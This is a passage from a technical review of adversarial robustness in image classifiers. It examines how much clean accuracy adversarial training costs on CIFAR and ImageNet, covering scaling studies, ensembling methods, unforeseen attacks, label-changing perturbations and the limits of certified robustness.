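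The evidence from a realistic network is less direct, because no one can yet measure or control superposition in such a network. Gorton and Lewis studied ResNet-18 classifiers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet to withstand attacks of different sizes. They trained sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activity as a combination of a few features, and found that these worked better on the more robust classifiers, as would be expected if those classifiers have less superposition. In the last group of layers, images altered with PGD also activated 2.8 times as many features as unaltered images. Gorton and Lewis conclude that superposition is a major factor in adversarial vulnerability, but acknowledge that their measures are indirect and that there may be other causes.

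Their account also offers another interpretation of the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. The alterations might carry over to ordinary images because they activate combinations of useful features that interfere with one another, in which case the images need not contain a separate class of fragile features.

Gorton and Lewis argue that if superposition is the main cause, the trade-off is unavoidable, because superposition lets a network perform like a much larger one and a robust network has to give up that advantage. Their experiments do not test this claim. The small networks reconstruct features rather than classify inputs, so they have no clean accuracy to measure, and the ResNet-18 experiments do not relate superposition to clean accuracy. The argument also applies most naturally to a network of fixed size. A larger network could give more features a direction of their own, so robustness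 might require more neurons and computation instead of lower accuracy. The superposition explanation would then be closer to Nakkiran's, which attributes the trade-off to models that are too simple, than to the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, in which the trade-off holds for models of any size.

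## Image experiments: the size of the accuracy cost and what reduces it

The proofs depend on facts about photographs that nobody can check, so experiments are needed to measure how much adversarial training lowers accuracy on real images. Papers on robust models rarely report this drop because, like RobustBench, they usually leave out the accuracy of an ordinarily trained model on the same images.

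### The gap between robust and ordinary models

*VanillaBench* compares each of 186 adversarially trained models from the RobustBench leaderboard with an ordinary network of the same design, or of a related design if nobody has published a figure for the same one. It also compares each model with the best ordinary model on Papers with Code, a site that collects published results. The gaps below are in percentage points of clean accuracy. CIFAR-100 images are the same size as those in CIFAR-10 but are divided into 100 classes.

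| Data and attack | Robust models | Their mean clean accuracy | Mean gap to the same or a related design | Mean gap, exact matches only | Mean gap to the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 7.59 | 7.92 (41 models) | 12.01 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 3.50 | 4.04 (9 models) | 7.71 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 17.47 | 13.96 (10 models) | 29.47 |
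| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 8.52 | 8.52 (30 models) | 17.88 |

Adversarial training accounts for only part of the accuracy gap between adversarially trained models and the best ordinary models, which often have newer designs and were trained on far more images. *VanillaBench* tries to allow for the extra data with a "no extra data" category, but the best accuracy in that category equals the best overall accuracy on every dataset. On ImageNet both are 91.0%, the score of CoCa, which was trained on captioned images. ImageNet has no captions, so the category apparently includes models that used extra data.

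The comparison by network design isolates the effect of training better, but 94 of its 184 matches are proxies, and some of these are poor. On CIFAR-100, *VanillaBench* lists the most robust model at 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its ordinary counterpart. That puts the counterpart at 95.34%, the figure *VanillaBench* gives for the same proxy network on CIFAR-10. It lists a similar network at 80.75% on CIFAR-100, so the 95.34% is almost certainly a mistake that inflates the average gap of 17.47 points. The ten exact matches, with a mean gap of 13.96 points, are a better guide, though the sample is small.

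On CIFAR-10 the same proxy probably understates the gap. Its accuracy is only 95.34%, although it stands in for networks with about seven times as many parameters as WideResNet-28-10, a standard design that scores 96.0%. In some close cases, the choice of proxy determines whether a robust model appears more or less accurate than its ordinary counterpart. *VanillaBench* counts the most robust model on the l2 list, which has 95.51% clean accuracy, as 0.17 points better, but it would be 0.49 points worse if compared with WideResNet-28-10.

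*VanillaBench* also makes the accuracy gaps on ImageNet look smaller by using the accuracies that ordinary networks reached with their original training recipes, although improved recipes exist. Several of its figure captions contradict its tables. One caption gives the highest clean accuracy of any robust CIFAR-10 model as 64%, while the tables give a mean of 87.49%. The tables are consistent with one another, so they are the better source.

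The ImageNet average is the best supported of the four. All thirty robust models are matched exactly to ordinary counterparts, and 29 of them used no extra training data. The average still combines very different models, since the largest gap is 20.51 points and one robust model beats its counterpart by 0.39 points. Mean clean accuracy rose from 62.56% for robust models published in 2019 to 77.35% for those from 2024, so a typical recent model loses less accuracy than this average.

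### Models that improved on both measures

The ten most robust l-infinity models on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard have a mean clean accuracy of 93.65%, six points above the mean for all 98, so greater robustness does not always come with lower accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' model had 87.3% clean accuracy and about 44% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Seven years later, the highest robust accuracy that *VanillaBench* lists is 75.28%, from a model with 93.6% clean accuracy.

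The newer models' results show that most of the accuracy loss in the early models was not inherent to the task. They do not refute the trade-off, which is the accuracy a trainer gives up when everything else stays the same, because the newer models also had more data, larger networks and better training recipes.

### Unlabelled and generated pictures

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, eased the shortage of training data by adding unlabeled images. They used the robust self-training described earlier, in which an ordinary model guesses the missing labels. The method can tolerate some wrong guesses because much of the information the images add is about how inputs vary.

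Later work replaced the unlabelled pictures with generated ones. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into pictures that resemble its training set by removing the noise in many small steps. It can then produce as many pictures as needed. Researchers have trained robust CIFAR-10 models on as many as 50 million generated pictures, a thousand times as many as in the original training set. Wang, Pang and colleagues reached 70.69% robust accuracy with this approach in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023).

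One likely reason that generated pictures help, even though they imitate the originals, is that they reduce overfitting. Yang and colleagues found that robust networks do much better on their training images than on test images, and a constant supply of new pictures makes it harder for a network to memorise individual ones. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained one model on generated pictures alone. It reached 93.27% clean accuracy and 71.7% robust accuracy, which made it slightly more robust than the 2023 model, whose training set included real pictures.

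Better generated pictures also gave a lower loss for the same amount of computation, and they made it more worthwhile to add pictures rather than parameters. Bartoldson and colleagues measured picture quality with FID, a score of how far the statistics of generated pictures differ from those of real ones (lower is better). They produced seven datasets with FIDs from 35.54 to 1.65 by changing the generator and the number of noise-removal steps.

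Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 CIFAR-10 models to compare the effect of generated data with that of other choices. They varied the network size, the training loss, the number of attack steps and other settings, then fitted a statistical model to predict robust accuracy from them. The most useful predictors were generated data, the training loss and the number of parameters. Without generated images, results depended heavily on the loss and on whether the trainer averaged the network's weights over time. With a million generated images, these choices mattered less and network size mattered more. This is some evidence that refining the loss partly makes up for a shortage of data.

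### Larger networks and more computation

Debenedetti and colleagues also asked how much further computation alone could take robustness. They divided their runs into 19 groups by the amount of computation used, took the best robust accuracy in each group, and fitted a power law:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = C \times (\text{computation})^{0.01}$$

Under this fit, ten times the computation raises robust accuracy only slightly, by a factor of about 1.023. A model with 57% robust accuracy would reach 58.3%, while the electricity bill would grow almost ninefold. The exponent is rounded to one significant digit, so the gain could be from about 0.7 to 2 percentage points.

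Debenedetti and colleagues conclude that more computation helps adversarial training less than it helps ordinary training. They trained no ordinary models, so they relied on published results for ordinary training, mostly on other tasks. Even a direct comparison on CIFAR-10 would be hard to interpret, because ordinary accuracy there is already 99.5% and can barely rise. Their fit covers only a hundredfold range of computation and at most a million generated images.

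Bartoldson and colleagues used far more data. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated pictures and fitted a formula for the loss:

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E'$$

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training pictures. The first term is the loss that a larger network would remove, and the second is the loss that more pictures would remove. E′ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and pictures. B′ and E′ depend on the quality of the generated pictures, and all the constants come from fitting the formula to the results.

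For high-quality pictures, the fit implies that the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate. By that standard, the 267-million-parameter model that Wang, Pang and colleagues trained in 2023 was too large for its training set. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training a 79-million-parameter network on more pictures with the same total computation. It reached 93.11% clean accuracy and 71.59% robust accuracy, the latter about one point higher than the larger network's. Their best model, a WideResNet-94-16 trained on 300 million different generated pictures mixed with real ones, reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy.

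The two studies differ less than their results suggest, because Debenedetti and colleagues measured gains under the training recipes of the time, while Bartoldson and colleagues showed that a better balance between model parameters and training images gives higher robust accuracy for the same computation. Both concluded that computation alone will not solve the problem. According to Bartoldson and colleagues' formula, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90% even with perfect generated images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors of 2024.

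The 90% figure is a long extrapolation, since the largest training run used about a billionth of that computation. The formula also assumes that the loss approaches a fixed limit. Two versions of the formula give fairly close limits for perfect pictures, 0.48 and 0.52, but both were fitted to the same experiments. All the networks were WideResNets, and a different design might have a different limit.

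### Attacked pictures that no longer fit their label

Bartoldson and colleagues then examined the attacked pictures to try to explain the predicted ceiling. Under AutoAttack, their best model misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures, including about 632 that it misclassified even without an attack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people then classified the originals.

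The people classified about 64% of the attacked pictures correctly, 25% lower than their accuracy on the originals. GPT-4 classified 44% correctly. Assuming the people would have been right on all 7,371 pictures that the model classified correctly, their accuracy on the full set of attacked pictures would average 90.46%, close to the formula's predicted ceiling.

Some of the attacked pictures no longer showed a clear object, and others appeared to show an object of the wrong class. Bartoldson and colleagues counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four people who classified it chose the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. The remaining 727 were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people chose the same wrong label as the network.

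The estimate that about a tenth of attacked pictures no longer fit their label comes from people's average error in classifying them. By a stricter count, 727 pictures, or 7.3% of the test set, no longer fit. Excluding these raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy to 96.46%. Part of the apparent shortfall in robust accuracy therefore comes from test pictures that no longer match their labels, but most of the model's errors are on pictures that people can still classify.

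The agreement between the human estimate and the predicted ceiling is weaker evidence than it appears. The human figure depends on the one network that the attack targeted. Gaziv and colleagues, whose 2023 study Bartoldson and colleagues cite, found that changes computed on robust networks fool people more often than changes computed on ordinary ones, so a better network might give a different human figure. The estimate also comes from only three people, all members of the research team, and the 7,371 pictures that nobody checked may include some that people would get wrong.

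Even so, the study weakens Yang and colleagues' argument, which relies on the distance between classes. People saw a different object in some CIFAR-10 pictures that an attacker had changed by no more than the usual epsilon, so the distance between pictures in the dataset did not guarantee that every small change would preserve the class.

Preliminary results from Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that the attacks used in training can also create invalid pictures, whose labels no longer fit. Training on these pictures could lower a network's clean accuracy without making it usefully robust. Nobody has yet measured how much of the accuracy loss comes from this.

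### Changing or combining trained models

The models with the highest robust accuracy under AutoAttack in *VanillaBench* all use MeanSparse, a method from Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024).

| Data and attack | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
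| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | Swin-L | 78.80% | 62.12% |

MeanSparse changes a network after adversarial training. It calculates the average value of each internal feature and replaces values close to that average with the average itself. The idea is that small deviations from the average contribute little to ordinary classification, but an attacker can combine many of them. On CIFAR-10, the MeanSparse model is 1.57 points more robust than the model of Bartoldson and colleagues, which has the same network design, and its clean accuracy is less than 0.1 points lower.

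MeanSparse sets a range of values to a single value, which leaves no useful gradient within that range, so part of its 1.57-point gain could come from obfuscated gradients. AutoAttack includes one gradient-free attack, which reduces this concern, but the gain could still shrink under an attack designed for MeanSparse.

Two papers disagree about which models lead RobustBench. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks the model of Bartoldson and colleagues first for CIFAR-10 and the 2023 model of Wang, Pang and colleagues first for CIFAR-100, while *VanillaBench* ranks MeanSparse first for both. *VanillaBench* also reports that RobustBench has no models newer than 2024.

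Another approach is to combine the outputs of a robust model and an ordinary one. MixedNUTS, by Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), does this without further training. It transforms the robust model's output so that its confident answers count for more, then averages the two models' probabilities. Averaging without this step works badly, because an attacker can make the ordinary model assign a wrong answer a probability close to 1.

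An invented example shows why the transformation helps. Suppose the robust model has 60% of the weight in the average and the ordinary model has 40%. On an attacked picture, the robust model gives the correct class a probability of 0.6 and the attacker's class 0.1, while the ordinary model gives the attacker's class a probability of 1. The weighted average is 0.36 for the correct class and 0.46 for the attacker's, so the attack succeeds. If the robust model's remaining probability is spread evenly over eight other classes, cubing its probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 1 raises the correct class to about 0.99. The weighted average is then about 0.60 for the correct class and 0.40 for the attacker's, so the attack fails.

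The ordinary model can still correct the robust model's mistakes on unaltered pictures, as long as the robust model makes them with low confidence. If the robust model gives a wrong class 0.45 and the correct class 0.35, cubing changes these to about 0.68 and 0.32. If the ordinary model gives the correct class a probability of 1, the average is about 0.59 for the correct class and 0.41 for the wrong one. The method therefore depends on the robust model being more confident when it is right under attack than when it is wrong on unaltered pictures.

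MixedNUTS has the highest clean accuracy of the 98 CIFAR-10 l-infinity models in *VanillaBench*, at 95.2%. It scores 0.11 points below its proxy counterpart, the smallest gap among those models. The comparison somewhat favors MixedNUTS, because it runs two networks on every image and its counterpart is a single network.

### Training methods from 2025 and 2026

Much recent work tries to improve both accuracies by changing how a network trains, without extra pictures or a larger network. In *Generalist++*, Wang and colleagues train two copies of a network, one on unaltered pictures and the other on adversarial examples. A third copy, which becomes the final model, holds a running average of their parameters. After 75 of 120 passes through the data, the method starts copying the average back to the first two at intervals to keep them from drifting too far apart. Each of those two can use a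 learning rate that suits its task.

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, compared a robust network's outputs before and after an attack and found, surprisingly, that the outputs changed less when the attack succeeded than when it failed. They concluded that standard adversarial training pushes too hard for identical outputs on the pictures the network still gets wrong. Their method, RPAT, adds a penalty that makes the output change steadily as the input moves from the original to the attacked picture. Halfway between the two, the output should have changed half as much as it does over the full distance.

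Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, tested more directly where the accuracy cost comes from. They selected training pictures that the network classified correctly but that an attack with a tenth of the usual epsilon could make it misclassify. Weakening the training attack on these pictures alone hardly changed robust accuracy and, at a suitable attack strength, improved clean accuracy. Weakening it on the other pictures badly reduced robustness. Their method, RAAT, uses the weaker attack on the first group and adds a penalty that encourages consistent outputs on blends of two attacked versions of a picture.

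Each method below used a ResNet-18, a fairly small network. The figures are clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy under AutoAttack, with an l-infinity limit of 8/255. The baseline is the result each paper reported for standard adversarial training.

| Method | CIFAR-10, baseline | CIFAR-10, new method | CIFAR-100, baseline | CIFAR-100, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist (ordinary and l-infinity copies) | 84.32 / 44.37 | 89.09 / 46.07 | 60.10 / 23.87 | 62.97 / 23.96 |
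| RPAT | 82.92 / 46.74 | 83.20 / 48.00 | 56.56 / 25.02 | 58.22 / 24.88 |
| RAAT | 82.92 / 46.74 | 83.69 / 47.94 | 56.56 / 25.02 | 58.53 / 25.65 |

The size of the gains depends on which paper's baseline is used. The same method on the same network and data gives 44.37% robust accuracy in one paper and 46.74% in the other two. The Generalist model's 46.07% is higher than the first figure but lower than the second. Its clean accuracy is nearly five points above the better baseline, so the gain in clean accuracy is much more convincing.

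The failed replication by Debenedetti and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They followed a recipe published in 2021 that was supposed to give 63.58% robust accuracy, but got 59.92% despite repeatedly checking their code and settings. That 3.66-point difference is larger than most of the robustness gains in the table.

Some gains also shrink when the baseline method is stronger. Averaging a network's weights over the course of training, a simple and older technique, brings standard adversarial training to 83.50% clean and 49.89% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a close relative of ResNet-18. That is more robust than either RPAT or RAAT without averaging. ReBAT, a 2023 method that already uses averaging, reaches 82.09% and 50.72%. Adding RPAT raises these to 82.63% and 51.00%, and adding RAAT raises them to 82.76% and 51.65%. RPAT also does not help every method. When Wang and Liu added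 it to MART, a method that emphasizes misclassified pictures, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 2.5 points and robust accuracy rose by only 0.3.

The Generalist method's advantage is smaller on ImageNet. With a ResNet-50, it raises clean accuracy from 64.02% to 65.48% and robust accuracy from 34.96% to 35.88%. With a wider network, the clean gain is less than half a percentage point. Wang and colleagues ran these tests on 5,000 images, so chance alone could move each accuracy by more than half a percentage point.

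Another strategy is to start with a network that already classifies well and change as little of it as possible. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang and colleagues give a pretrained network one pass of adversarial training to find the parameters with the largest gradients, then continue adversarial training on only those, about 5% of the total. On CIFAR-10 with ViT-B, a network pretrained on ImageNet, this gave higher robust accuracy than updating every parameter. Clean accuracy was about three points higher than with LoRA, a common method that trains small added matrices instead of the original weights. Sparse fine-tuning saves memory rather than computation, because each step still computes the full gradient.

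Wang and colleagues argue that these parameters are specific to robustness, so leaving the others alone protects clean accuracy. Their own test supports this only in part, because the parameters also matter for ordinary classification. Setting the top 5% to zero in a trained model reduced robust accuracy from 43.60% to 3.70% and clean accuracy from 85.04% to 29.82%. Setting a random 5% to zero did little harm to either.

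### The cost with the same network and the same data

The best evidence for a trade-off comes from experiments that change only the training objective. In the TRADES runs of Zhang and colleagues, for example, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell as robust accuracy rose. *VanillaBench* reports 93.02% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for an ordinarily trained ResNet-18, about nine or ten points above the standard adversarially trained versions. The Generalist model reduces that gap to about four points with the same network and no extra training images, so standard adversarial training gives up more accuracy than its robustness requires.

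It is harder to say how much accuracy adversarial training would still lose with the best current methods. On CIFAR-10, the most robust models are within about two and a half percentage points of an ordinary WideResNet-28-10, but they are much larger and were trained on hundreds of millions of generated images. The ordinary network was trained on only the original 50,000 images. More data and a larger network could also have raised its accuracy, in which case the comparison understates the accuracy lost to adversarial training.

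Both scaling studies used only CIFAR-10, so they do not show whether the same pattern holds for larger photographs. Debenedetti and colleagues ruled out ImageNet because of the computation involved, as even one of their larger CIFAR-10 runs took more than 16 days on four graphics processors. The missing comparison on CIFAR-10 would take less computation. Nobody has published the accuracy of an ordinary WideResNet-94-16, and training one on the same generated pictures as the robust version would show directly how much accuracy is still lost in making the network robust. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a step of adversarial training takes nine times the computation of an ordinary step, so the ordinary network would need only about a ninth of the computation they used for the robust one.

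## Tests with changes the model was not trained on

The robust accuracies in the previous section were measured against attacks that make the same kind of change, up to the same size, as those used in training. They indicate how accurate the model would be against other attacks only if robustness carries over from one perturbation set to another.

### Attackers who need not stay close

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found that more than fifty papers on defences used nearly the same rules, under which the attacker receives a random input and may change it only slightly. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to obey those rules and could not find a convincing one. They also sorted attackers by which inputs each attacker is free to submit.

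| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, with changes nobody could notice | No convincing case |
| A given input, with any changes that keep its content | Someone streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Any input that looks genuine to a person | A banned visitor who disguises his face from cameras while guards look on |
| Any input that carries a certain content | Spam, malicious programs |
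| Anything at all | A thief unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Viewers of a pirated boxing match will put up with cropping or a wide border, so the pirate can make large and obvious changes. A spammer may build an image from scratch, which leaves no original to stay close to. The author of a malicious program can change any number of the features the detector uses, as long as the program still runs and does its work. Subtle changes can still help these attackers, for example by delaying discovery, but they are not limited to them and can try a more visible change if a subtle one fails.

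The best-known example, a stop sign altered to fool a self-driving car, fits the rules no better. A vandal can cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, which defeats every classifier and requires no knowledge of machine learning. The usual norms also don't match what people notice. Shifting a picture by one pixel is barely visible, but for most pictures it is a large change in every common norm.

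Gilmer and colleagues tried two crude attacks on the MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had yet broken within its l-infinity limit of 0.3. The first changed the background without limit but left the digit and its immediate surroundings alone. The digits stayed legible, but the model's accuracy fell to zero. The second drew a line at a random angle across the picture. It needed no knowledge of the model and took a median of six tries to cause an error.

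An even simpler attacker submits unmodified inputs until the model gets one wrong. Adversarial training makes this easier because it lowers clean accuracy. In the ResNet-18 figures for CIFAR-10 given earlier, clean accuracy was about 93% with ordinary training and 83% with standard adversarial training. At those rates, an attacker would need about 14 random images on average to find an error in the ordinary model and about 6 in the adversarially trained one.

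Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with this part of the paper in a separate subsection. He argued that for security, the number of errors usually matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and reuse them against other models. He has a point, since a pirate who wants one particular boxing match to pass the filter gains nothing from the filter's mistakes on other videos. But the loss of clean accuracy is a weakness against attackers who don't care which input gets through.

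### Training on one kind of change and testing on another

*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) defines an unforeseen attacker as one whose perturbation set includes every perturbation assumed during training, plus others. Such an attacker can do at least as much damage as the assumed one, and the standard objective does not limit how much more. Most experiments use "unforeseen" more loosely, for changes that differ from those in training.

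In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained 48 models, each against one of eight attacks, on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Three of the attacks limit the l-infinity, l2 or l1 norm of the change (the l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes). The other five warp the picture, alter its JPEG-compressed form, or add fog, snow or a striped texture called Gabor noise. The attacks tune these effects to fool the model rather than applying them at random. The snow attack, for instance, uses the model's gradient to adjust the brightness and direction of the flakes until the model makes a mistake.

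Attacks of different kinds have no common unit of size, so Kang and colleagues tested each at six strengths and computed a score:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{sum of the model's accuracies at the six strengths}}{\text{sum of the best accuracies from training on that attack}}$$

A score of 100 means that the model does as well as models trained specifically against that attack, not that it is 100% accurate. The table gives some of the results, with limits on a colour scale from 0 to 255. The last column averages the six attacks other than l-infinity and l2.

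| Training | Limit | Clean accuracy | l-infinity score | l2 score | Mean score on six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| l-infinity | 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 54.2 | 30.7 |
| l-infinity | 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| l-infinity | 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| l-infinity | 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| l2 | 150 | 86.6% | 38.0 | 49.4 | 27.1 |
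| l2 | 1,200 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
| l2 | 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |

In tests by Kang and colleagues, training against l-infinity changes of up to 4 triples the mean score on the six other attacks, so a good deal of robustness carries over. But even the best average, about 51, is far below the scores above 80 that models reach against an attack they trained on. Kang and colleagues conclude that existing defences provide little robustness to unforeseen attacks, which is a harsh reading of these results.

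Robustness carried over to other attacks also peaks and then declines. As the l-infinity limit rises from 4 to 32, the l-infinity score climbs from 72 to 88, while the mean on the other attacks falls by about ten points and clean accuracy by thirteen. Testing only with l-infinity attacks would miss these losses. Wang and colleagues write in *Generalist++* that l-infinity training typically compromises l2 robustness. In these runs, it does so only at the larger limits, since the l2 score rises from 17 to 74 before it falls.

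Training with l2 changes works better than training with l-infinity changes. The l2 model with a limit of 2,400 beats the l-infinity model with a limit of 16 on clean accuracy, on l2 attacks and on the six other attacks. Some of this advantage may come from the choice of test attacks, because l1 is among the six and resembles l2 more than fog does. Still, l2 training also helped considerably against warping, snow and Gabor noise, and fog was the only exception. Adding l-infinity attacks to l2 training barely changed the average.

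The weakest adversarial training, with an l2 limit of 150, lowers clean accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point and nearly doubles the mean score on the six other attacks. Raising the limit from 150 to 2,400 adds another 24 points to that score but lowers clean accuracy by almost ten points. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of simple picture edits instead of adversarial examples, raised the score from 13.2 to 23.2 for a network trained on all of ImageNet, and also raised clean accuracy.

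Robustness can fail to carry over even when only the size of the change differs. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) used attacks that look for the smallest change that fools a model on each picture. The results show how the model's accuracy declines as epsilon, the limit on the size of the change, grows. The curves of different models cross, so a ranking at one epsilon can be wrong at another. When the researchers changed epsilon from RobustBench's value, 17 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places in the ranking under l2, and all ten ImageNet models moved at least two under l-infinity. They suggest ranking each model by how far its whole curve falls below the best accuracy any tested model reaches at each epsilon.

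### Changes that alter the true label

Raising epsilon to defend against attackers who make larger changes leads to the opposite failure, in which the model keeps its answer even though the picture now shows something else. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) call this excessive invariance in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*.

In two hypothetical photographs, each 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel from 0 to 1, a bird fills a square of 150 by 150 pixels in one and 20 by 20 in the other. If painting a squirrel over the bird changes each colour value in the square by 0.3, the l2 length of the change is 0.3 times the square root of the number of values changed, or about 78 for the large bird and 10.4 for the small one. Brightening either whole photograph by 0.05 is a change of length 19.4, which is larger than the change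 that replaces the small bird, but the photograph still shows a bird.

An epsilon of 20 works for the large bird because it covers the brightening and stops far short of the squirrel. For the small bird, the same epsilon requires the model to answer "bird" when the photograph shows a squirrel. Lowering epsilon to 10 removes that mistake but leaves both photographs unprotected against brightening. No l2 limit works for the small bird, since any limit that includes the brightening also includes the squirrel. In a real example from Tramèr and colleagues, a change of length 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length is imperceptible.

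A better measure of distance would solve the problem, but finding one is provably as hard as the original classification task. If a measure always placed pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes, one labelled picture per class would be enough to classify every other picture by its nearest match.

They then looked for this failure on MNIST, where models withstand much larger changes than on photographs. For each of 100 test digits, a program found the most similar training digit of another class, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and used it to alter the test digit within the limit. One of the researchers also altered digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. The program's changes succeeded 21% of the time with an l-infinity limit of 0.3 and 37% of the time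 with a limit of 0.4. The handmade changes succeeded 88% of the time with a limit of 0.4.

When digits were altered within the 0.3 limit so that people read them as a different digit, an ordinary network gave the new label 33% of the time, and a network adversarially trained at that limit never did. The percentages are rough because they come from a few dozen digits at most, but every robust model tested did worse than the ordinary one.

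One of those models came with a valid proof that, for 87% of test digits, no l-infinity change of up to 0.4 could change its answer from the correct label. On the program's 100 altered digits, the model's answer matched the original label 96% of the time but matched people's answers for the altered digits only 63% of the time. On the handmade digits, it matched people's answers 12% of the time, about as often as guessing would.

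The standard robustness test doesn't detect this because it treats the original label as correct for every change within the limit. MNIST digits are also centred and tidy, so crude features predict the class better than they would for digits in general. For example, the number of bright pixels helps identify an 8 in MNIST and remains useful after changes of 0.4, although it isn't what makes a digit an 8. People saw new digits after changes of 0.3, even though Yang and colleagues found that MNIST training digits of different classes are more than twice that far apart.

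It is less clear how much this matters for photographs at the usual limits. An epsilon of 8/255 is about a tenth of 0.3, though the human study described earlier found some CIFAR-10 pictures that no longer fit their label even at that size. On MNIST, training with an epsilon below 0.1 made models worse than ordinary ones at noticing changed digits. The excessive invariance also extended to changes larger than the training limit, which robustness hardly does. Adding shifted and rotated digits to the training made models agree with people more often, but those trained on large changes still did worse than an ordinary network.

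### Robust models and human categories

The training objective does not directly constrain where a model places the boundary between two classes outside the perturbation sets. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested whether robust models place it where people do. They compared four ImageNet classifiers in pairs, all adversarially trained with an l-infinity limit of 4/255. For each pair, they chose two classes, such as lion and race car, and searched for inputs to an image generator that produced a picture one model confidently classified as a lion and the other as a race car. They made 1,008 such pictures from eight classes. Sixty people then chose between the two classes, with ten people judging each picture.

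Each classifier matched individual people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on pictures designed to make it disagree with another model. The majority choice of the other participants matched an individual's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The models did no better on pictures that people classified unanimously.

Part of the first result follows from the design. The two models being compared always disagree and people have only two options, so each choice matches exactly one of them, and the average over the four models has to be about 50%. One model could still have scored far above the others, but none did.

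A better measure of the gap comes from 17 other robust models on RobustBench, which were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues found no significant link between robust accuracy and agreement with people among the 17 models.

The comparison covers only robust models, so it can't show whether adversarial training widened or narrowed the gap. Earlier work cited by Reznik and colleagues suggests that the training narrows it. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 pictures designed to make a robust model and an ordinary one disagree, people tended to agree with the robust one. All the models in the comparison were built for one threat model, ImageNet with l-infinity changes of up to 4/255, and models trained on other perturbation sets might agree with people more or less often.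 The generated pictures also lay outside the perturbation sets used in training, so no model's answers on them violated the robustness it was trained for.

### What a certificate guarantees

Attacks can only fail to find an error, while a *certificate* proves that none exists within a certain distance. For a given input, it gives a radius within which no change can alter the model's answer, whatever method the attacker uses. Randomized smoothing, a common way to obtain one, classifies many copies of the input with random noise added and takes the most frequent answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the l2 radius is

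$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where p_A is a cautiously low estimate of the share of copies in the most frequent class, p_B is a cautiously high estimate for the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.64. Because the shares are estimates, the guarantee holds with high probability and not with certainty.

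Certificates are valuable in tests with known labels. If a model classifies 60% of test pictures correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5, no attacker limited to changes of l2 size 0.5 can reduce its accuracy on the test set below 60%, as long as the changes don't alter the true labels.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that a certificate is much less useful once the model is in use, because nobody then knows the true label. The certified radius shows that the answer is stable, not that it is correct. A classifier that gave every picture the same label would get a certificate for every one. If an attacker has already altered an input enough to fool the model, the wrong answer may have a certificate too, so the defender cannot use a certificate to tell whether an input is genuine. An attacker who can see the radii can also use them to guide a search for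 adversarial examples.

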